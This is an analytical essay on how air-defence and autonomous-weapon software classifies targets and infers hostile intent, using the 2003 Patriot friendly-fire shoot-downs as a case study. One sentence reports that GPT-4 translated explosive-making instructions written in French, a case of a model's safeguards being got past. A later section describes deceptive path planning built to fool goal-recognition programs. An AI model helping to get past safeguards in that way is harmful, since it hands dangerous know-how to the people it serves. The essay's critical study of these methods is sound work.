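Air-defence software works with tracks, a track being a series of radar readings that the software attributes to one object. For each track it can calculate how close the object will come and when. Let *r* be the object's position relative to the battery and *v* its velocity. If it keeps flying straight at a steady speed, the time to its closest approach and its distance at that time are

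*t*\* = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|² and *d*\* = | *r* + *t*\**v* |

An aircraft 30 kilometres east and 10 kilometres north of the battery, flying due west at 250 metres a second, will pass 10 kilometres north of the battery (*d*\*) in 120 seconds (*t*\*). The pilot may turn, so the software repeats the calculation with every new reading. For an object coming straight at the battery, the time to impact is the distance divided by the speed.

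The software also uses the type of object, which it infers from speed, height and radar reflection, and the object's reply to an identification signal. In the military system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a ground station sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because airliners don't carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's transponder can break.

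The designer still has to combine these quantities. She could write rules, for instance that a track is hostile if it will pass within 5 kilometres, is descending and hasn't answered. Such a rule is easy to read, but it treats an aircraft that will pass at 4.9 kilometres quite differently from one that will pass at 5.1.

Weights avoid the sharp edge. The designer scores each track from 0 to 1 on several measures and adds up the scores, multiplying each by a weight for its importance. Here are two invented tracks:

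| Measure | Track A | Track B | Weights of officer 1 | Weights of officer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of approach | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Urgency | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Danger of its type | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No reply | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first officer's weights, track A scores 0.74 and track B 0.61. With the second officer's, A scores 0.54 and B 0.78, so the battery would deal with B first. The arithmetic is right both times, but the officers disagree about whether a slow aircraft overhead is worse than a bomber further off, and the ranking depends on which opinion the designer adopted.

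A Bayesian network replaces scores with probabilities. It is a diagram of causes and effects, with a number for how likely each effect is given its causes. Suppose that there is one enemy track for every hundred friendly ones, that enemies never reply and friends fail to reply 2 per cent of the time, and that 80 per cent of enemies but 10 per cent of friends descend towards the battery. For a silent, descending track the odds of an enemy are then

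(1 / 100) × (1 / 0.02) × (0.8 / 0.1) = 4

or four to one, a probability of 80 per cent. Multiplying the two factors assumes that silence and descent have nothing to do with each other once we know whose aircraft it is. That fails for a friendly aircraft which has taken a hit, lost its transponder and dived for home. A designer can add a box for "damaged" to the diagram, with arrows to both signs, and the calculation will come out right, but she has to have thought of it.

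Testing any of these methods requires ground truth, which is scarce because real attacks are rare. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, report that researchers on military intent recognition mostly build their own data from simulated battles, each with different measurements and different definitions of the labels. There is no common public benchmark, so they compare a new method with rival methods they have adapted to their own data. A good result therefore shows that the method recovers what the simulation's author put in. Live trials are of limited help, because missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in war, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. Agreement with experienced officers wouldn't prove a method correct either,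 since the two officers above disagree with each other.

### When two sensors disagree

Evidence can also conflict outright. Suppose one sensor supports "hostile" with a belief of 0.9 and leaves the remaining 0.1 open, while another supports "civilian" with 0.8 and leaves 0.2 open. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, is distinctive in allowing belief to be left open. In ordinary probability, the first sensor's remaining 0.1 would have to go to "civilian", but here it can go to the set {hostile, civilian} without being divided between the two.

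To combine the two, the software multiplies every belief from one sensor by every belief from the other:

| | Sensor 2: civilian, 0.8 | Sensor 2: open, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor 1: hostile, 0.9** | contradiction, 0.72 | hostile, 0.18 |
| **Sensor 1: open, 0.1** | civilian, 0.08 | open, 0.02 |

The four products add up to 1, but 0.72 of the total sits in a cell that can't be true, because the track would have to be hostile and civilian at once. Researchers disagree about what to do with it. Dempster's rule throws the contradiction away and scales up the rest, dividing each of the other cells by 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Yager's rule moves the whole 0.72 to "open". The results are:

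| | Hostile | Civilian | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Yager's rule | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

Both results are correctly calculated, but under Dempster's rule the track is probably hostile, while under Yager's its identity is unknown. This difference can decide whether a weapon fires. If the first sensor's belief rises to 0.99 and the second's stays the same, Dempster's rule gives "hostile" 0.95, enough to pass a firing threshold of 0.9, although the second sensor still strongly supports "civilian". Yager's rule gives "hostile" only 0.20.

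Dempster's rule is reasonable if both sensors are sound, independent and observing the same object, because any conflict between them is then due to chance. If a sensor may be broken, or the two may be pointing at different aircraft, the conflict is a warning, and Yager's rule preserves it. But a system that always used Yager's rule would report "open" in every difficult case, which Bhutia and colleagues criticise as little use to a pilot.

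They propose a compromise that gives the conflicting belief to chosen groups of similar aircraft. For evidence that arrives over time, they also compute a distance between the old and the new beliefs. If it exceeds a threshold, the software stops combining them and starts afresh. For the beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8 above, the distance is about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer again has to decide whether that is too much. So there are several exact mathematical rules for treating conflict, but choosing among them requires knowing why the sensors disagree.

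### The list of possibilities

Yager's 0.74 expresses only limited ignorance. It means "hostile or civilian, we can't tell which" and excludes any other possibility, because the theory begins with a set of all the hypotheses and assigns every belief to some part of that set. A Bayesian network also needs a list, as do rules and weights, which can only sort tracks into named categories. These lists are often short. Bhutia and colleagues use eight types of target and the labels "hostile", "non-hostile" and "suspicious". Ren's examples of a drone operator's possible intentions are straying, snooping and malicious intrusion.

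In 1979 American missile-warning computers produced false reports of a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Machine Failing* attributes the alarm to training data that entered the system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Someone choosing between "attack" and "no attack" on that evidence might well have preferred "attack", because training data is meant to resemble one. The correct explanation, that the computers were replaying an exercise, is easy to write down once someone has thought of it.

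The list cannot be repaired simply by adding "something else", because Bayes' rule then needs the probability of the evidence given "something else". Nobody can say how often something else descends at 250 metres a second without answering its radio until they have said what that something is.

A more practical repair is an alarm for tracks that fit none of the categories well. If an object hovers and then flies at three times the speed of sound, its behaviour is very improbable for every listed type, and the software can pass the case to a person. This alarm is worth having, and it resembles the rule "if in doubt, don't fire". However, it can miss an unlisted thing that resembles a listed one. A farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle doesn't trigger the alarm, because he fits the "infantryman" category well.

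Some autonomous weapons need only a short list of situations. A ship's gun has to distinguish little more than objects that are about to hit the ship from objects that are not. A weapon at a guard post needs a list of the kinds of people who might approach and their reasons for coming, and that list has no natural end.

### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a related difficulty when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. They could easily write what an action changes, but they also had to write what it leaves alone. Suppose that a sentry shouts a challenge at the stranger. A program that reasons only from its axioms can't conclude that the stranger is still armed afterwards, unless someone has supplied a line such as

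armed(*x*, *s*) → armed(*x*, after(shout, *s*))

where *s* is the state of affairs before the shout. It needs another line to conclude that the barracks haven't moved, and another for the time of year. With 20 possible actions and 100 properties there could be 2,000 of these lines, nearly all recording that nothing happens.

Logicians have largely solved the problem in this original sense. Raymond Reiter's solution, from 1991, uses a single line for each property:

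armed(*x*, after(*a*, *s*)) ↔ arms(*a*, *x*) or (armed(*x*, *s*) and not disarms(*a*, *x*))

In words, someone is armed after an action if the action armed them, or if they were already armed and the action didn't disarm them. This takes 100 lines, where the first method took up to 2,000. But the designer must know every action that can arm or disarm a person, so the method still depends on a complete list, now of actions instead of hypotheses. If the designer forgot that a companion can pass the stranger a pistol, the program will still conclude that he is unarmed after it happens.

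Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name for a wider problem: how a reasoner works out which of the many things it knows are relevant to a situation, without going through them all. At the guard post, it matters that the harvest is on. The price of grain doesn't matter, unless it has fallen so far that farmers are marching on the post in protest. A ceasefire signed that afternoon, 500 kilometres away, may matter more than anything the camera can pick up. No one can list the relevant facts in advance, because whether one fact is relevant depends on the others. Suchman describes much the same ability when she argues that orders rely on an unstated ability to see whether they apply.

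This argument counts against the idea that enough carefully written facts and rules amount to an assessment, but it doesn't prove that no machine could assess a situation. People manage it with finite brains, though they often miss what matters. Air-defence designers mostly avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what counts. They give the software position, speed, height, whether there was a reply, and perhaps a few other readings, and treat everything else as irrelevant. That can work for years, but it can fail when one of the excluded facts matters.

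### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies tracks and can run an engagement by itself. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The batteries had orders to shoot down ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

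Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at the speed and height that the published procedures required. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

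The official summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains how the classification worked. In outline, the rule was

antiRadiationMissile(*x*) ↔ profile(*x*) ∈ *M* and not replied(*x*)

where *M* is a set of flight profiles. The designers had based *M* on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made it very broad, and a Tornado coming in to land fell inside it. The inquiry found nothing to suggest that the computer misapplied the criteria. It objected to the criteria themselves, which should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. The crew, too, had complied with their rules of engagement. American investigators likewise concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado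 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second half of the rule failed because the Tornado was friendly but did not reply to the battery's IFF. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew got no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew of the failure.

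The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The computer's inputs did not include the facts that mattered most, such as which aircraft were due home and by what route. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

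This case counts against Suchman's decision to exclude from her argument defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device. The Patriot was meant to be such a system, but its signals were ambiguous. However, the Tornado is weak evidence that nobody *could* write adequate rules, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is a foreseeable possibility. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre's finding that testers had already identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody had corrected it or included it in the operators' training. Better criteria were available. A narrower *M* might have missed a missile that Iraq had bought in secret, but the inquiry plainly thought that risk worth taking.

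The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles hit near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the US Central Command's summary, which found that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Another battery did the same seconds later. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain the original mistake.

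Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. He is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, and he led the US Army's work on operators' vigilance after the shoot-downs. He says that the missile track was a false one caused by radar interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired, and its interceptor hit the F/A-18.

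If Hawley is right, the classification rules were not the main problem here, because they received a track with no object behind it. The case fits the mathematics of combining evidence much better. Suppose that each battery supports "missile" with a belief of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 open. There is no conflict, so Dempster's and Yager's rules agree, and the combined belief is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

But both rules assume independent evidence. If the same interference produced both reports, the second adds almost nothing, and the belief should have stayed near 0.8. Neither rule has a term for where the reports came from, so a person or another program has to determine that before applying either one.

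A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, examined the system as a whole and found its software and procedures "a poor match to the conditions". Their design suited heavy missile attacks, in which almost everything on the screen is hostile. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month during which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. In the earlier Bayesian example, a silent, descending track had an 80 per cent probability of being hostile when there was one enemy for every hundred friends. With one enemy for every 4,500, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The example's figures are invented, and a count of sorties is only a rough guide to what a radar picks up, but a rule that is sensible in a missile barrage can clearly be dangerous when almost every aircraft is friendly.

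Hawley traces the mismatch further back, to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from that system. Few other objects fly at that height, and Safeguard's designers could tolerate a great deal of risk in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and says that early studies had already produced evidence against using the automatic mode for conventional air threats. Nevertheless, the Army had great trust in the mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley leaves aside whether the Patriots had stopped many Scuds.

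The task force judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since it engaged all nine ballistic missiles and none of them caused any damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Mistakes of identity were not confined to Patriot crews. An American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The task force wanted working IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and more control by operators. Corridors are attractive because they arrange the airspace so that the rule works there, much as the planners of a radar-hunting mission choose an empty valley.

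Giving operators more control helps only if they have information that the software lacks, and time to use it. People took part in the decision in both shoot-downs, and in the Tornado's case they accepted the computer's label. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire has continued elsewhere too. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, after a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait;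 Pilots Safe* (2026) announced the incident but did not establish whether people or software had made the mistake.

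## Whether an intention can be defined and inferred

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado by its flight profile and its failure to answer identification signals. Nothing in the program represented what the two crew members were trying to do, which was to land. To add that, an engineer would have to define intention and then find a way to infer it from sensor readings. Defining intention is much easier than inferring it, though people who doubt that machines can assess intentions often treat the two as one task.

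### Intention as commitment

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a definition in logic. They took from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that someone who intends a thing is committed to it and doesn't merely want it. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In slightly simplified form, for a person *x* and a state of affairs *p*:

persistentGoal(*x*, *p*) ↔ believes(*x*, not *p*) and [wants(*x*, *p*) until (believes(*x*, *p*) or believes(*x*, never *p*))]

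In words, *x* believes that *p* isn't yet true, wants it to be, and will keep wanting it until he believes either that it has become true or that it never can. To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of doing it knowingly, so a man who sets off a mine by tripping over it didn't intend to.

Suppose that *p* is "the guard post is destroyed". An infantryman with *p* as a persistent goal will look for another route if the path is blocked, whereas someone with a passing wish to attack might go home. The infantryman may expect the explosion to wake the village, but he isn't committed to waking it. If he heard that the villagers had already left, he wouldn't look for another way to disturb them.

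Cohen and Levesque recognised that this definition makes people too stubborn. A soldier usually stops when his officer calls off the attack, even though the post is still standing and could still be destroyed. They therefore added a version in which *x* may also drop the goal once he no longer believes some reason *q*, such as "my orders are to attack". But somebody still has to specify *q* for each person, and nobody knows what would make a stranger on a path give up his goal.

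The definition also treats beliefs as all or nothing, so it can't easily represent a man who thinks it 60 per cent likely that the post is empty. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that logics of this kind don't combine easily with statistical learning, which makes them poorly suited to any system that has to work with noisy data.

### Intention as what a choice depends on

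Another definition is, roughly, that someone intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action made no difference to it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this into a formula, assuming that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility for them.

Say that destroying the post is worth 100 to the infantryman, that the danger of walking there costs him 30, and that he doesn't care about the crops he will trample on the way. The test is to fix one outcome, so that it happens whatever he does, and then compare his options again:

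| | He walks to the post | He stays in his trench |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 70 | 0 |
| Post destroyed either way | 70 | 100 |
| Crops trampled either way | 70 | 0 |

If the artillery were going to destroy the post anyway, he would stay where he is, so he intends its destruction. If cattle were going to trample the crops anyway, he would still walk, so the trampling is only a side effect.

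This simple test fails for people who have more than one sufficient reason. Imagine a deserter who wants to get out of the war and also to collect a reward for handing in his rifle. Each is worth 50 to him, and the walk costs 30, so walking is worth 70. If only his escape were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 50 and he would still walk for the reward. The same holds the other way round, so the test implies that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is to fix outcomes in groups. With both guaranteed, staying is worth 100, which beats 70. Their condition for intending to affect an outcome by doing *a* is

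EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with the outcomes in *O*′ as *a* would leave them)

where EU is expected utility, *a*′ ranges over a set of alternatives to *a*, and *O*′ is a group that contains the outcome in question. No smaller part of the group may satisfy the condition, or else any side effect could slip in alongside a real reason.

What a person intends can depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down another that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, a farmer who carries a rifle home intends to get home if the alternative is staying in the fields all night, but to protect himself, perhaps from wolves,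 if the alternative is walking home unarmed. The second comparison addresses why he carries the rifle, which a sentry would probably want to know.

Ward and colleagues refined the formula to pick out particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Under a related definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a person could intend a lucky outcome over which he had no influence, so an attacker who hopes for fog would count as intending it. Under Ward and colleagues' newer definition, people can only intend what they believe they can bring about. Intention also depends on what a person believes about his surroundings. A farmer who doesn't know that the army moved its post onto his usual path overnight walks up to a military position without intending to.

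The same researchers offer a version that needs no access to anyone's beliefs or values. An observer fixes an outcome in the real world and watches whether the behaviour changes:

behaviour(world) ≠ behaviour(world with the outcome fixed)

They apply it to a program that plays a video game in which a character runs to the right and collects a coin. When experimenters put the coin in front of one version of the character, it kept running to the right-hand end. It hadn't been running there to get the coin, although anyone who had watched only the ordinary game would have thought so. Another version, trained with the coin in many places, no longer ran to the end of the level when the coin was in front of it.

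Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and values if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. People don't meet the first condition. The test can also mislead when an intervention changes more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating *in order to* teach him. It more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for.

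### What these definitions leave out

A villager accepts a fee to carry a bag to the gate of the post. He knows that there is a bomb in it, but he cares only about the fee. He would still carry the bag for the money if the bomb were going to explode anyway, so under Ward and colleagues' definition he doesn't intend the explosion, although he is as dangerous to the sentries as a fanatic. The definition is meant to capture what lawyers call direct intent, which covers outcomes that a person wants. It leaves out indirect intent, which also covers side effects that the person foresees as almost certain.

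For a weapon, then, an everyday intention may be the wrong thing to define. Hostile intent, in the military sense of a threat of imminent attack, needs no reference to wants at all:

hostileIntent(*x*, *t*) ↔ *x* will attack within a minute of *t* unless somebody stops him

The man with the bag satisfies this, and the deserter doesn't. Similarly, some legal tests don't depend on a person's state of mind. The Red Cross's 2009 test for direct participation in hostilities, for example, concerns what an act is designed to do.

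Intentions can therefore be written down, even in the narrow sense of rules that people can read and criticise. An officer could follow the table about the infantryman and dispute its numbers. But the formulas assume that beliefs, values and alternatives are already known, and the short definition of hostile intent refers to the future. No sensor on the gun measures any of these, so they have to be inferred.

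### Working backwards from movements

The usual method is inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run this backwards by asking, for each goal the person might have, how likely someone with that goal would be to act as he did. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1.

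Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this as a theory of how people think. In experiments published in 2009, they showed people animations of a figure moving around simple obstacles towards one of several marked places, and asked which place it was heading for. Their model's probabilities closely followed the viewers' judgements. This is good evidence that people reason somewhat like the model, but not that people or the model can infer real intentions accurately, since the animated figures had no intentions.

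At about the same time, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to use ordinary planning software for goal recognition. For each possible goal, the software finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If including the actions adds little or nothing to the cost, they fit that goal well. The designer doesn't have to write out every plan an attacker might follow, but still has to list the possible goals and specify the cost of each action.

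Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, a study partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, use a version for moving targets that shows where the assumptions come in. The probability of each step depends on how far it takes the target out of its way:

P(step | goal) ∝ e<sup>−*α* × detour</sup>

The number *α* measures how strictly the target keeps to the shortest route. Suppose the path above the guard post forks, left to the post and right to the village, and taking the wrong branch adds 20 metres to either journey. A walker goes left. If *α* is 0.1 per metre, this multiplies the odds that the walker is heading for the post rather than the village by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If *α* is 0.01 per metre, because people here stroll about and stop to talk, the factor is only about 1.2, and the turn is almost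 worthless as evidence of where the walker is going.

Yin and colleagues' algorithm estimates *α* as it runs and allows the target to change its destination. In one simulated case, versions that assumed a fixed destination kept relying on old evidence after the target had turned, and placed its goal in the opposite direction from its movement. Over 500 simulated journeys with 45 possible destinations, the full algorithm gave the true one an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for a version with neither feature. This is much better than guessing, which would give about 0.02, but 0.34 is far too low to justify shooting anyone, and the simulated targets moved in the way the algorithm assumed.

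In that study, "intention" means a destination. The infantryman and the deserter have the same destination, so watching them walk down the path doesn't help an observer tell them apart. The observer can distinguish them only by something they would do differently, such as how they hold the rifle or whether they call out.

### What one suspicious sign is worth

Suppose that the army has found such a sign. It appears in 90 per cent of attackers and in only 5 per cent of other people, which would be an excellent result for anything a camera can detect at dusk. One approacher in 1,000 is an attacker. If the person on the path shows the sign, the probability that he is attacking is

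(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent. Out of 100,000 people who come down the path, 100 are attackers and 90 of them show the sign, but so do 4,995 of the others. A gun that fired at everyone with the sign would shoot about 55 harmless people for each attacker.

A second sign that is equally good and independent of the first raises the probability to about 24 per cent. A third raises it to 85 per cent and a fourth to 99 per cent. If the gun fired only at people who showed all four, it would shoot about 66 of the 100 attackers and, on average, fewer than one of the 99,900 others. On these figures, inferring hostile intent looks feasible even when attackers are rare.

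As in the air-defence examples, however, the multiplication works only if the signs are independent. If the first is walking fast and the second is failing to answer a challenge, a frightened farmer may do both. If half of the harmless people who show the first sign also show the second, instead of one in twenty, the two together give only about 3 per cent. Engineers could measure this overlap among farmers by recording them, but measuring it among attackers would be far harder because there are so few.

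The prior probability matters as much here as it did for the Patriot. During an assault, when half of the people approaching might be attackers, a single sign makes it 95 per cent likely that the person showing it is an attacker. Somebody must therefore have assessed the situation before the sign can justify or forbid a shot.

### Goals, rationality and the same behaviour

An observer who infers goals from actions has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour can't supply this assumption. Let *R* stand for what a person wants and let the planner *p* be whatever process turns wants into behaviour *π*. The observer sees only *π*, and has to recover the other two from

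*p*(*R*) = *π*

A man who walks up to the post may want to reach it and be good at getting what he wants. He may instead want to stay away from it and be perfectly bad at getting what he wants, or he may want nothing and just be walking. All three explanations fit his behaviour, and watching him in more situations doesn't rule any of them out, because each can be made to match whatever he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, since absurd explanations like the last two are about as simple as any that exist. Their result holds when the observer places no restriction on the planner and has only behaviour to go on. Once the observer assumes that people are roughly rational, as in the formula with *α*, the absurd explanations are ruled out. The result therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals, but it does prove that part of the answer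 comes from an assumption, which somebody has to defend on other grounds.

The theorem is also less of a problem for a gun than for a psychologist, because two explanations that agree about everything a man would ever do also agree about whether he will attack. The sentries don't need to choose between them. But the sentries have seen him walk for only a minute or so, and must predict from that what he will do next. Any such prediction relies on assumptions about him, and an assumption that suits a trained soldier may be badly wrong for a drunk, a child or a man with a head wound.

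### People who act to mislead

Inverse planning normally assumes that the target ignores the observer, but an enemy who knows about the gun won't. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, computer scientists in Australia, studied deceptive path planning from 2017 onwards. They asked how someone can travel to a goal so that a goal-recognition program rates a false goal as more probable for as long as possible. A deceiver can follow the stretch of route that suits both destinations, and can calculate the last point before his route reveals the real one.

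Suppose the post and the village well are each 200 metres from where an attacker starts, and 60 metres from each other. If he walks straight to the well and then turns towards the post, he covers only 60 metres more than by the direct route, and every step of the first 200 metres counts as evidence that he wants water. From the well he can run to the post in about 12 seconds.

Masters and Sardina's analysis assumes known destinations on a known map, and an observer who doesn't expect deception and whose method the deceiver knows. A more suspicious observer can allow for deception by raising the probability she assigns to an attacker walking to the well. This keeps her from being fooled, but she learns little from what she sees. If attackers imitate farmers perfectly, the probability of an attack stays at one in 1,000, just as an ambiguous photograph left the odds on a child soldier unchanged.

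An attacker can't perfectly imitate a harmless person forever, because at some point he has to attack. Deception mostly delays the moment when his behaviour reveals his intention. This delay is acceptable for defenders who can wait, perhaps behind a good wall, but dangerous for those who need to stop a man with a bomb before he is within reach.

### What two recent classifiers learned

Several research groups have skipped explicit planning and trained programs to label intentions directly. An air-combat study by Bhutia and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reports 93 per cent accuracy at predicting whether an aircraft is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The meaning of that figure depends on where the correct labels came from.

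The researchers generated the flights by computer, 500 for each of eight types of aircraft or missile, with every flight lasting 20 seconds. They counted a target as attacking if it was getting closer, was pointing towards the observer's aircraft and, when behind it, was flying in broadly the same direction. They then sorted the types into levels of threat. The published rules for the labels amount to this:

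| Type of target | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter, air-to-air missile | hostile | suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone | hostile, and also suspicious | non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter, small civilian aircraft | suspicious | non-hostile |

One cell contains two labels because the written definitions of "hostile" and "suspicious" overlap. The mistake may be in the text rather than the program, but it shows how a short specification that looks precise can contradict itself.

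The table also has no column for which side the target is on. A friendly fighter that comes up from behind to join its leader is getting closer, pointing at him and flying the same way. The rules therefore label it hostile, and a classifier that gives it the same label is counted as correct.

The classifier's inputs are its estimates of the target's type and the share of each second for which the target met each of the three attack conditions. These are the quantities the rule uses, so the classifier learns to reproduce the rule. Some of the 7 per cent error probably comes from mistakes about type, which the system gets right 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy can be higher for intent than for type because mistaking a bomber for a fighter does not change the intent label. The paper's method for combining evidence over time made the predictions more confident and steadier, but a plain decision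 tree also reached 93 per cent.

Accuracy fell to 81 per cent when random noise was added to the inputs at a level of 0.5 on the study's scale, and to 75 per cent at 0.7. But an opponent doesn't behave like random noise, and Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model deceptive or cooperative behaviour, both of which they call common in real combat.

*DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a classifier for the intentions of small drones, with classes such as delivery, photography, reconnaissance and attack. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who asks for extra scrutiny, and the intent results come from one training run on simulated flights. It deserves attention mainly because it compares its neural network with a trivial method, which flattering studies leave out. The network labelled 94.9 per cent of 30-second stretches of flight correctly, while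 the trivial method, using eight summary statistics, managed 89.9 per cent. On whole flights, the trivial method's accuracy reached up to 100 per cent.

The trivial method's score reflects how the simulation was written. If eight averages are enough to tell an attack from a delivery, the simulated attacks and deliveries differ in obvious ways. Bayizere acknowledges this, calling the classes authored constructions. When he changed several features of the simulated flights at once, accuracy fell to between 60 and 62 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The network still has an advantage over the trivial method when the measurements are noisy, because it can average over many moments.

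The preprint also suggests that the evidence arrives late. In its simulated attacks, the distinctive features appear only in the last five to eight seconds of a 30-second stretch, when the drone settles on a heading and begins its final descent. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 to 240 metres in that time. Bayizere expects real attackers to imitate civilian flights, which would make the evidence arrive later still.

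Both scores measure agreement with a label that the researchers' own rule or script supplied, not with what any pilot intended. A classifier that scored 100 per cent on either test could be useless or quite good against an enemy who flies differently from the simulation.

### Testing against known intentions

If hostile intent is defined as a coming attack, engineers could in principle get a better label by waiting to see whether the person attacks. But once a gun fires on its own prediction, nobody can observe whether the person would have attacked. Engineers would therefore have to collect the data beforehand, while human sentries guard the post and the gun only makes predictions. The record would grow slowly because attacks are rare, and it would have gaps because sentries shoot too.

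Defenders can also prompt people to reveal more about their intentions. A shouted warning is a small version of Ward and colleagues' experiment, because it changes the situation and lets the sentries see who adapts. Suppose 60 per cent of attackers keep coming after a warning and only 2 per cent of other people do. Continuing to approach then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. Together with the earlier sign, which multiplied them by 18, it would raise the probability from one in 1,000 to about 35 per cent. The army could warn the person again, or close the gate, before it had to decide whether to fire.

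DARPA's URSA programme (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy) planned to work this way. It sought to distinguish hostile people from bystanders in cities, using drones and ground sensors that could issue warnings and record the responses. In a scenario the agency published, someone leaves the normal pedestrian routes and heads for a military installation. A drone warns him by loudspeaker. He disappears into a building, comes out by another door and resumes his approach. The system then tries progressively sterner warnings, including a flash-bang device and a harmless laser dot. When he still doesn't change course, it alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it did and how he reacted.

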